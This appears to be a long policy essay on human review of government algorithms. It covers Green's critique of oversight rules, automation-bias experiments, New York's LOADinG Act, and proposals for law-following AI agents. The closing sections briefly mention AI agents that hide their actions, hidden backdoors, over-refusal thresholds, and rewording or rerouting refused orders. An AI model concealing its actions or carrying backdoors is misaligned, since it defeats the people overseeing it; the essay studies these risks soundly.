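Both reviewers override 4 percent of decisions, so a manager who sees only that rate cannot tell them apart. The careful reviewer cuts the number of wrong decisions from 50 to 30, while the random one raises it to 86, which is worse than having no reviewer.

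A very low override rate limits how many errors reviewers can have corrected. Polish clerks changed fewer than 10 in every 1,000 profiles, so if 50 in every 1,000 were wrong, more than 40 of them stayed wrong, even if every change was a correction. Nobody knows the true error rate, but a questionnaire with fixed answers would have had to be remarkably accurate for so few changes to be enough. A high override rate sets no such limit, since the overrides could be mostly right or mostly wrong.

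Monitoring the override rate can also do harm. If the careful reviewer's manager tells her to halve her overrides, and she cuts the good and bad ones equally, she will catch 15 errors instead of 30. Allegheny's monthly meetings carried this risk because staff believed the number of overrides counted against them, whether or not the overrides were right.

An agency can tell the two reviewers apart only in cases with known errors, and Allegheny got such cases by accident. An agency could also look for such cases by having experienced staff decide a sample of files without seeing the system's output, then comparing the results. Waiting for outcomes to reveal errors is less reliable, because many never come to light. If the county wrongly screens out a call, no investigator visits, and it may never learn that the child was in danger. If a labour office wrongly puts someone in profile III, nobody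 finds out whether a training course would have got them a job.

The result also depends on who decides what counts as an error. De-Arteaga and colleagues could identify miscalculated scores, but in their main comparison they used the model's corrected score as the standard. Suppose the tool correctly applies its formula to a family whose father is in jail and produces a score of 18. If a screener persuades her supervisor to override the score because the father has no contact with the child, she would count in that comparison as having rejected a correct score.

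## Ben Green's case against human oversight rules, and the experiments that test it

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that people generally cannot oversee algorithms in the way governments ask them to, and that rules requiring this oversight therefore make faulty systems look safe. He mentions that staff in Allegheny County made up for many of their software's wrong scores without knowing that it was faulty, but he thinks most of the evidence supports his argument.

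### What the 41 policies require

Green searched for recent laws and bills on AI and privacy, and followed up policies that he found in academic work and the news. He also gathered documents about two controversial kinds of risk score, those used in US criminal justice and Allegheny's. He kept only the texts that discussed how people should use or oversee an algorithm, which were 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of policy guidance and ten documents about the risk scores. He then sorted these texts by their main requirement.

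| Central demand | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR |
| Human discretion over the decision | 14 | Canada's directive that a person must make the final decision in high-impact cases |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition |

These counts don't measure how common each kind of rule is worldwide. Eleven of the 20 limits on "solely" automated decisions are the GDPR, its counterpart for police work and national laws that implement the GDPR. All ten risk-score documents are among the 14 that stress discretion. The survey also predates both US memoranda and the final AI Act, although Green included the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act in the "meaningful" group.

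### Why Green thinks the rules fail

A limit on "solely" automated decisions leaves out most of the systems that worry people, because courts and child-welfare offices already have someone who makes the final decision. An agency without such a person can add one who signs everything. (The EU Court of Justice made this harder in the SCHUFA case, after Green wrote.)

Rules that stress discretion depend on people knowing when to use it. Green cites experiments in which people ignored good predictions and relied on bad ones, so their overrides usually made things worse. Police in London using live facial recognition believed its matches about three times as often as the matches were right. US judges regularly departed from risk scores, but often to detain people whose scores favoured release, and they were often harsher towards Black defendants than white defendants with the same score.

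Green also thinks the reviewer's job is close to impossible. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes. This argument is strong when staff and software work from the same facts, but much weaker when the reviewer knows something the software doesn't, as Allegheny's screeners did after listening to a caller.

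None of the seven documents that call for "meaningful" involvement defines the word, but they suggest that the reviewer should be able to disagree, understand the algorithm and weigh all the relevant information. Green replies that reviewers in most high-stakes settings can already disagree, and that the evidence on the other two criteria is discouraging.

Green's best example of muddled reasoning is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a score for the risk of rearrest, when sentencing. The court relied on judges to use their own discretion, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score that may not change any sentence can't improve sentencing, so judges would have no reason to consult it.

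Green's second complaint is that a promise of human review lets an agency promote an algorithm's strengths, then play down its influence when critics object. Austria's employment service praised its job-seeker algorithm as objective and precise, then told critics it was only a "second opinion" that staff would check. US practice since 2022 supports Green's complaint. ICE cited its officers' review when it classed ELITE, its address-finding tool, as not high-impact.

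### Who gets the blame

If a reviewer is supposed to catch every error, any error that gets through looks like her fault. Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article that Green cites. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the institutions behind it.

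Green's main example is from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. Representatives of all three companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, yet he blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

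The chief had a point, since a detective who arrests someone on a match alone has skipped most of the investigation. Green accepts that operators should not be immune. But he argues that leaders who install a bad tool without evidence that staff can oversee it should not be able to blame staff for failing to do so. A leader who can discipline a detective after a scandal also has less reason to give up the software.

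Reviewers can fail for reasons they can't control. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a Dutch benefits tool whose entry in a public register emphasises that a caseworker has the final say. If the government database Avola relies on is out of date, the caseworker has to notice, or someone may wrongly lose a benefit. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns that laws that overlook such limits invite "scapegoating", and argues that responsibility should depend on what each oversight arrangement can achieve.

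Staff who write with AI now face the same problem. Stanley (2025), in *The AI Trapdoor Lying in Wait for Workers*, discusses police officers who let a language model draft their reports from body-camera audio. He compares them to pilots who kept pulling the wrong lever although they knew the right one. "Human error" was an accurate description of the pilots' mistakes, but blaming the pilots would not have prevented more of them.

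### What people do with AI advice

Much of the evidence Green relied on came from lay volunteers making predictions in laboratories. Later experiments include more professionals, though few of them are government officials.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest experiments, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had performed well. A third of the professionals had no AI, a third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest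 had a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

The professionals followed the two AIs at the same fairly low rate. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the better-graded one only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. But even this limited reliance passed on the bias. Without AI, they had slightly favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women and Italians. A reviewer who often disagrees with a system can therefore still make decisions that reflect its bias.

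People may also rely on advice selectively. In Dutch experiments that Gaudeul and colleagues cite, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave participants who were not officials a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants did not trust an algorithm more than a human expert, but they followed either kind of advice more readily when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. When the two researchers repeated the test on Dutch civil servants, they again found no automation bias, and they found no selective use of the advice. They suspected that a recent scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits had made the civil servants more alert.

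In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested working police officers on a mock predictive-policing system whose recommendations only sometimes agreed with their professional intuition. The officers trusted it only when it confirmed what they already thought. This selective trust protects the public from a bad recommendation if the officer's instinct is sound, but it also means a fair system could do little to correct an officer whose instinct is prejudiced.

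*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the most useful recent experiment, which tested advice from a language model. In it, 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits each answered 45 difficult questions about food stamps. The caseworkers are not officials, because they help people apply but do not decide claims. However, the questions reflected mistakes that government eligibility workers make. Some caseworkers saw no advice, while the others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had fixed in advance how many suggestions were wrong.

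| Accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers | Average score of the caseworkers |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Even a poor chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy on average. But a wrong suggestion cut accuracy on easy questions by two-thirds. Caseworkers mostly got these questions right on their own, so many must have dropped a correct answer because of the suggestion. They also rejected plenty of good advice. On hard questions, suggestions that were always correct raised their accuracy from 22 percent to only 65 percent. With the best chatbots, caseworkers did much worse than if they had copied every answer.

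*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found a similar mixture of errors. Members of the US public followed incorrect advice from an algorithm in 9.0 percent of trials, and cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9 percent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

These results support Green's view that human oversight is unreliable, but not the idea that reviewers approve everything. In most of these experiments, people disagreed with the machine freely, and often when they should not have. Rubber-stamping may be more common in real offices than in experiments because clerks, unlike volunteers, have queues to clear and nervous supervisors, both of which Polish clerks gave as reasons for agreeing with the machine.

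### Explanations, training, warnings and accountability

Policymakers often propose that software should explain its outputs. Green cites studies in which explanations did not help people use predictions better, and sometimes made them trust wrong ones more. In one study, this happened even when the explanation was unrelated to how the algorithm worked. Selten and colleagues also tested explanations on police officers, who still trusted only the recommendations that matched their own view. Explanations may not help reviewers do their job better, though they still matter to a person who wants to challenge a score.

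According to the research Green reviews, training can reduce automation bias but not remove it, and the bias persists even when people are explicitly told to verify the system's output. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, which might reflect their training, but cadets also differ from the public in many other ways. They were not much more likely than the public to accept good advice.

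Warnings also seem to have little effect. Gaudeul and colleagues told every participant with the generic AI that it took account of gender and nationality, and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Those participants followed it as often as others followed the fair AI. Nobody used the generic AI without the warning, so the experiment can't show whether the warning had a smaller effect. The Wisconsin court had also relied on warnings when it ordered that a list of concerns about COMPAS accompany each score.

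There is better evidence for holding reviewers accountable. *Computer Says No* (2021) reports that people who feel accountable for a decision examine it more thoroughly and take in more information, which reduces automation bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite similar findings, but add that time pressure and complex tasks may have the opposite effect. Much also depends on what reviewers must justify. Reviewers who must justify the quality of every decision have reason to read the file, but those who must justify only their overrides, as ICE supervisors and Allegheny's screeners had to, are under pressure to agree with the tool.

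Having reviewers record a preliminary decision before they see the AI's advice is also promising. Green cites experiments in which people who did this made better use of advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise suggests making users think slowly and deliberately, and helping them form accurate expectations of a system early, because first impressions strongly affect how they use it later. Recording a preliminary decision adds time to every case, so a manager who bought the software to clear a backlog may resist it.

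### Other reasons to keep a person

Green judges oversight mainly by whether it improves decisions. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that people in automated systems may have other jobs, including protecting dignity, making someone accountable and slowing a process down. A reviewer could be poor at spotting errors and still do one of these well.

Dignity is perhaps the easiest to appreciate. A woman who is about to lose her disability benefit may want to explain herself to someone who can understand what the loss would mean, even if that person makes no fewer mistakes than the software. *Better Together?*, an article on the EU AI Act (unrelated to the child-welfare experiment of that name), treats empathy and accountability as parts of fairness, alongside freedom from discrimination. But a reviewer who never meets or hears from the woman can offer her little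 empathy, and most reviewers that the US memoranda and the AI Act require don't have to speak to anyone.

A named reviewer also gives the public and the courts someone to question, which is useful if she can say what the agency told her to do. But if she had no real control over the result, questioning her may only make her the scapegoat that Elish described.

Even rubber-stamp review takes time, and this delay deserves more attention than it usually gets. Suppose an agency wants to cut off 100,000 people. Software with no reviewer could finish overnight. If a person must spend two minutes on each case, the work takes about 3,300 hours, or roughly 21 working days for 20 reviewers. During that time, someone might leak the plan or a court might stop it. The agency would also have to involve 20 people who know about the plan.

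Crootof and colleagues conclude that policymakers should "regulate the human-in-the-loop system" as a whole. They would decide what the person is for, then design the work around that purpose. A reviewer meant to catch errors needs independent information, while one meant to cause delay mainly needs a process that cannot go ahead without her. A manager who sees the second reviewer only as a quality check will regard the delay as waste.

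### Is weak review better than none?

Defenders of the present rules can argue that agencies will use these systems anyway, so even a reviewer who catches one error in ten spares someone its effects. The experiment with food-stamp questions offers some support, since caseworkers with a poor chatbot did better than those with none and could reject some of its mistakes. Removing the reviewer would also remove the dignity, delay and witnesses she may provide. Green does not want governments to drop human oversight and let algorithms run alone.

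The argument is right about a system that is certain to be used and whose reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. ICE officers rejected most recommendations to release people, which shows that the second condition can fail badly. Green mainly challenges the first condition. If a council approves a fraud score only because staff will check it, the realistic alternative was no fraud score. The promise of review then leaves wrongly flagged claimants worse off, even if reviewers catch a few errors. Weak review does more good when an agency adds it to a system already in use than when the agency uses it to justify adopting one.

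### Spotting an error and refusing an order

None of these experiments tested official refusal. The chatbot's suggestions were right or wrong according to an expert's answer key, and no manager told the caseworkers to choose a wrong answer. An official who gets an unlawful order may see the problem at once. If a minister tells a benefits office to reject every applicant from one country, a clerk can know that this is illegal without being good at detecting bad predictions, but she needs courage to refuse and some protection when she does.

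Evidence about errors matters when the order is hidden in the software, for example in a model that scores one nationality as a higher risk. The experiments give little reason to expect a reviewer to notice this, especially if the scores match what she already believes.

Gaudeul and colleagues came closest to the question of willingness when they interviewed 13 of their participants afterwards. These professionals saw their role as representing their employer, put its interests ahead of their own view of what was fair when the two conflicted, and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. Thirteen volunteers from private-sector panels cannot represent civil servants, who may have sworn an oath or have legal protection for refusing. But their answers suggest that knowing about unfairness is not enough to make people resist it.

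Green also imagines an ideal overseer who follows every accurate output and overrides every inaccurate or biased one. Even she could not prevent the harm done by a system that is unjust when it works perfectly, such as one that accurately finds people whom the government has no right to pursue. Her good work would also make the system harder to criticise. Training reviewers to spot errors better could therefore succeed completely without changing whether officials refuse to take part in unjust systems.

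### Green's alternative

Green proposes shifting the main decision from the reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to publish a written justification and get it approved.

In its justification, the agency would first address whether it should use the algorithm at all. Green would ban some uses outright, including facial recognition by police. For others, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, judged by rigorous tests and by openness about its code and data. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If it needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can do most of the decision-making. In the mixed cases, people should keep deciding alone unless research shows that the algorithm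 helps them.

The agency would then have to show that its staff can oversee the system. Green suggests quick experiments with lay volunteers to find the obvious problems, then tests on the practitioners who will use the system. For a fraud model, examiners could judge old claims with and without the score, and the agency would go ahead only if the score improved their decisions. It would also need a plan to monitor their work afterwards, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. Green found no policy that required such tests before use. M-25-21 has since required agencies to test high-impact AI beforehand, but not to prove that reviewers catch its mistakes. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* called for a similar requirement in the EU while the Act was still a proposal.

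Finally, the public or an elected body would review the report. Green's local model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests something like notice and comment, the procedure in which an agency publishes a draft regulation, invites comments and responds to them.

An obvious objection is that a small agency may not be able to afford experiments on its own staff, and each major software update could make the results out of date. Delay can also hurt people. If caseworkers with a good chatbot answer 76 percent of questions correctly and those without one answer 49 percent, every month of testing leaves applicants with worse advice. Green would presumably reply that the agency cannot know its chatbot is good until it has tested it. Limiting the full process to decisions about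 income, liberty or family life would partly address these objections.

Requiring public approval offers limited protection. Voters may approve a harsh system aimed at an unpopular group, and few ordinary people comment on technical proposals. Notice and comment doesn't require the public's approval, because the agency that proposes the rule also makes the final decision. A president who wants a system can have his own appointees write the justification, read the objections and adopt it anyway, though a court may later review their reasoning. Cambridge's council is a better check because it can reject a department's request and doesn't work for that department.

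The proposal also has a gap concerning official refusal. It would leave simple, rule-bound decisions, the most common kind governments make, mostly to trustworthy algorithms. A system might deserve that trust when it is approved and lose it when a later administration changes a setting, as ICE did with its detention tool. With no officials left in the process, nobody could refuse. Green's monitoring might eventually reveal the change, but the agency would be monitoring itself. Requiring new approval for any significant change would help more, and it would give any remaining official a clear legal ground for refusing to use the altered system.

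## Two alternatives: a legal definition of review, and software that refuses unlawful orders

Green would require agencies to show that their reviewers can do the job before relying on them. Two other approaches are meant to secure the power to refuse more directly. New York State wrote a reviewer's powers into a statute but repealed them before they took effect. A group of legal scholars proposes building the refusal into the software.

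### New York's definition

On 21 December 2024, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York State Senate's *Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-Making in Government Act* (2023), known as the LOADinG Act. It barred state agencies from buying or using automated systems to deliver public benefits, or for any other function that materially affects someone's rights or welfare, without "continued and operational meaningful human review".

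The reviewers had to be trained to use the system and understand its risks, limitations and workings. They also needed the authority to intervene in its decisions, including the power to "approve, deny, or modify any decision" that it recommended or made. The duty to review was firmer than anything in the federal memoranda. It had no "where practicable" qualifier, allowed no waiver, and covered software that applies fixed rules, so a New York agency could not have run a formula like Robodebt's without a reviewer.

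The act also required an impact assessment signed by at least one of the people responsible for the review. Under M-25-21, the person who accepts the risk signs, and that person may never see a case. A New York reviewer who thought a fraud formula had no legal basis could have declined to sign, and the agency could not have started using it unless another reviewer signed. The agency needed a new assessment every two years and before any material change that might alter outcomes. A change like ICE's 2017 removal of the release recommendation from its detention tool would have required one. Each assessment had to reach the governor and legislative leaders 30 days before the system went into use, and an agency had to stop using a system if the assessment found biased outcomes.

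### Enacted twice, repealed twice

None of this applied. The review requirement was due to start a year after signing, but Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended* reports that Hochul signed a revision on 14 February 2025. The revision was a chapter amendment, a bill that changes a new law on terms the governor and legislative leaders have already agreed in private. The text published by the New York State Senate removes the definition of meaningful human review and the ban on unreviewed systems. The legislature then restored part of the scheme and repealed it again.

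| Signed | Human review | Impact assessments | Protection of public jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Condition of using or buying a system | Required | State employees, covering existing and future duties |
| February 2025 | Removed | Removed | State employees, covering existing duties only |
| December 2025 | Definition restored within impact assessments | Required of state and local agencies | Extended to school districts and public universities |
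| February 2026 | Removed | Removed | Extended to counties, cities, towns and villages |

The New York State Senate (2025) text was weaker than it looked, because it restored the definition almost unchanged but left out the ban on unreviewed systems. It required an assessment of tools "permitted under" an earlier section with human review, but that section only required agencies to publish a list of their tools. The New York State Senate (2026) text repealed this version before it took effect.

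The Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act*, which traces all four laws, reports that the sponsor's memorandum for the first amendment called some of the original provisions unnecessarily burdensome. The negotiations left little public record, so it is unclear who wanted the review requirement removed. The think tank opposes the job protections and emphasizes that unions helped draft their extension.

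Three parts of the scheme remain in force. The state's technology office must publish an inventory of AI systems, excluding software that follows fixed rules. State agencies must list the automated tools they use for hiring, pay, discipline and other employment decisions, and local bodies must do so "to the extent feasible". The job protections run until 1 July 2028.

New York also has an administrative rule on human review. The NYS Office of Information Technology Services' *Acceptable Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024) requires staff to make the final decision wherever AI affects the public, and prohibits "automated final decision systems". But the office can amend this policy at any time, and agencies can ask it for an exception "to support a business function". According to Bay News 9's *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI* (2025), the state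 comptroller found in an audit that agencies were using AI, for example to monitor prisoners' phone calls, with too little guidance. The comptroller also found that the state had no process for checking whether agencies followed the human-oversight rule, according to the Manhattan Institute.

### What the definition would have given a reviewer

The definition was strongest on authority, one of the five things a reviewer needs in order to refuse. It used the plain word "deny," and the act set no limit on the reviewer's reasons for denying. She would also have had better information than her federal counterpart, because the impact assessment had to include tests for accuracy and bias. But she had no express right to see the claimant's file or her colleagues' denials.

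The definition set no minimum time per case. It gave her "control" of the process, which suggests that a decision should wait for her, but an agency could have argued that she had control if she could reverse a benefit cut a week later. It also did not stop a manager from giving her a lower rating for denying too much. The job protections addressed a different danger by preventing an agency from replacing her with software, though they also preserved any safeguards against discipline in her union contract.

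Those job protections are now the part of the scheme that matters most for official refusal. An agency may not transfer duties its employees currently perform to an AI system, so a caseworker who decides today whether to suspend a benefit should still have that duty next year. But the law does less to protect her judgment than her job, because the agency can say that she still performs the duty even if the software recommends every suspension and her manager expects her to approve 200 a day.

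Unions can enforce the job protections and have a motive to. In September 2025 the Civil Service Employees Association filed a charge against the Nassau County district attorney's office, alleging that automated data entry had cut its members' overtime. The union relied on bargaining law and its contract because the statute did not yet cover counties. A union can show that members have lost overtime much more easily than it can show that they have stopped thinking about the files they approve.

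The Manhattan Institute objects that the ban applies even when nobody loses a job or any pay, so agencies cannot hand routine processing to software that would do it faster. The criticism is fair, because keeping a clerk to copy figures from one form to another does little to preserve official refusal and makes claimants wait longer. A narrower law could protect the duty to make adverse decisions and let agencies automate the copying.

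### Software that declines

The second proposal allows for the possibility that AI agents may take over much of the government's work, and would require them, too, to refuse illegal orders. *Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe and three other legal scholars, argues that the law should give AI agents duties of their own, but no rights, and require developers to design them to comply even when the person instructing them wants otherwise. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025), a critique of the idea, draws an analogue from Spanish law.

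The four scholars use the example of a prison to explain why government has the greatest need for law-following AI agents. A prisoner must take a medicine every day for a month or suffer permanent damage to his eyesight. He insults a guard, and the warden punishes him by forging a doctor's instruction to the pharmacist to stop the medicine. The prisoner can sue a human warden under federal civil rights law, and the state will probably pay. He can't sue an AI warden, because an AI agent is not a "person" under that statute. In a state with strong immunity, he can't sue the state either, and the medical staff are not liable because the agent deceived them. Because penalties after the fact would not protect him, the scholars want to bar AI agents from such posts unless they are demonstrably law-following, much as criminal convictions bar people from the FBI.

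In earlier proposals for law-abiding machines, programmers would translate a few rules into code. Under this one, the agent would read statutes and court decisions as a lawyer does, keep track of changes in the law and consult human lawyers in hard cases. It would not have to obey every law. The scholars give priority to the central parts of constitutional and criminal law and to basic tort law, and would perhaps let an agent do some things that might be illegal.

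They leave open how sure the agent must be before it refuses, and that threshold determines which mistakes it makes. Suppose an agent receives 100 orders and correctly estimates that each has a 30 percent chance of being unlawful. If it refuses anything above 20 percent, it blocks all 100, including about 70 lawful orders, but if it refuses only above 50 percent, it carries out all 100, including about 30 unlawful ones. At a benefits agency, blocking lawful orders would leave claims unpaid, and carrying out unlawful ones would cut benefits illegally.

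To enforce the design, the scholars would require agents to be tested before deployment and would bar any that scored too low from high-stakes government roles. Congress could also let people sue the federal government for harm done by agents that were not law-following. The scholars doubt lawsuits would be enough, because government immunities are broad and capable agents may hide what they do.

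The proposal for law-following AI does not settle who would run the test for government AI agents. If the executive branch tests its own software, a president who wants obedient agents can have his appointees lower the pass mark. In their research agenda, O'Keefe and colleagues ask how far Congress could control such systems by attaching conditions to their purchase, and how anyone could be confident that a system had no hidden "backdoor" that made it behave lawlessly. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal in August 2025, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) does not claim that they reached a consensus.

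### Whose reading of the law?

People often dispute whether an order is unlawful. A law-following agent handling immigration detention in late 2025 would have had to choose between the Board of Immigration Appeals, which had accepted ICE's broad reading of mandatory detention, and the many federal judges who rejected it. *Law-Following AI* argues that law is still a better guide than ethics because it has recognised sources and official ways to settle disputes. That is true, but settling a dispute can take years, and the agent has to act on cases in the meantime.

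The executive branch can also produce law that suits it. The Office of Legal Counsel, part of the Justice Department, writes legal opinions for the rest of the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues are concerned about its growing role in effectively immunising legally dubious actions. If an agent treats these opinions as binding, the president's lawyers can end its refusal by writing a memo. If it ignores them, software is overruling the government's lawyers. The agent could instead give an opinion weight but not let it override a clear statute or court order. That would stop the crudest abuses, but opinions could still sway the agent in doubtful cases, where officials most want them.

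A simpler method for whoever configures the agent is to control what it knows. If the prison's pharmacist, rather than its warden, were a law-following agent, it would see a doctor's note that appeared genuine and stop the medicine, obeying the law as far as it could tell. An agency could likewise falsely tell a benefits agent that claimants had already received the notice the statute requires. A human reviewer needs a source of information outside the system for the same reason, but she can at least phone someone to check.

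### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The company that trains a model also influences what the model will refuse, and nobody elected the company. This objection has already reached the courts. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk, which would bar Pentagon contractors from doing business with it, according to Goodwin and Salem.

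In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company asked on 13 October for a rehearing. The appeals ruling still stood as of mid-November.

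The case is an imperfect test of law-following AI because Anthropic wanted to rule out two uses whether or not they were legal. A government has a good argument that a contractor should not decide which lawful weapons the military may use, just as a company that sells trucks does not choose where the army drives them. But Goodwin and Salem observe that only the company's resolve, and no legal safeguard, kept the department from using Claude in autonomous weapons. This worries them because the next vendor may have less resolve.

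The majority's reasoning could nevertheless cause trouble for a developer whose model refuses only illegal orders. Training a model to refuse anything influences it, and an administration could call that influence a security risk too. The developer would be much safer if a statute required the refusal, because it would then be carrying out Congress's decision. Goodwin and Salem suggest laws of roughly this kind. Congress could bar contractors from supplying AI with autonomous-weapons or mass-surveillance capabilities, or make the Defense Department certify that it does not use AI for those purposes. They cite as precedent a section of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2019 that restricts purchases from certain Chinese companies. They also want career civil servants to build the government's own tools, which would end the vendor's veto but put the model's training under the president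 whose orders it might have to refuse.

### A person and a program as refusers

A law-following agent would carry out an order that is lawful but wrong. A reviewer who is sure that the woman in the shelter is honest may refuse out of conscience to suspend her benefit, even if the statute allows it. The agent would find a legal basis and suspend the payments. Its designers could also give it moral views, but they would then be choosing values for the government, which is the objection to Anthropic.

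Fear of punishment also restrains people. The risk of prosecution under a later president gives an official a reason to refuse even if her conscience does not. Software has no such fear, so its refusal depends entirely on whether the design works. This is an advantage when superiors apply pressure, because software has no mortgage or performance review to worry about. The Social Security staff who kept DOGE's access open might have acted differently if they had had neither.

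People who refuse an order can also report it. Goodwin and Salem recall that a career civil servant's disclosure drew attention to the first Trump administration's attempt to withhold military aid from Ukraine, which led to an impeachment. Government AI will keep secrets by default. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether designers could make it report to Congress in appropriate cases, and automatically reporting every refused order would be more reliable than depending on an employee's courage. But an executive branch that controls the software has little reason to add this feature, and an agent that misread an order could send classified plans to a congressional committee.

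Software should be more consistent than officials, because every copy applies the same test to every order. ICE officers, by contrast, rejected most recommendations to release people and almost none to detain them. But if the software misreads a statute, every office that uses it makes the same mistake at the same time, whereas when one official misreads a statute, her colleagues may still read it correctly.

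Replacing an official who refuses an order can attract public attention, as it did when Nixon lost two officials in one evening before getting Cox dismissed. Replacing an AI supplier can be slow, since Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon have all built Claude into products that the government uses. The government announced a six-month phase-out of Anthropic's products in federal agencies and later softened it. Changing a model's instructions takes far less time. If the software declines an order, an official can also reword it or send it to a different model without anyone having to resign.
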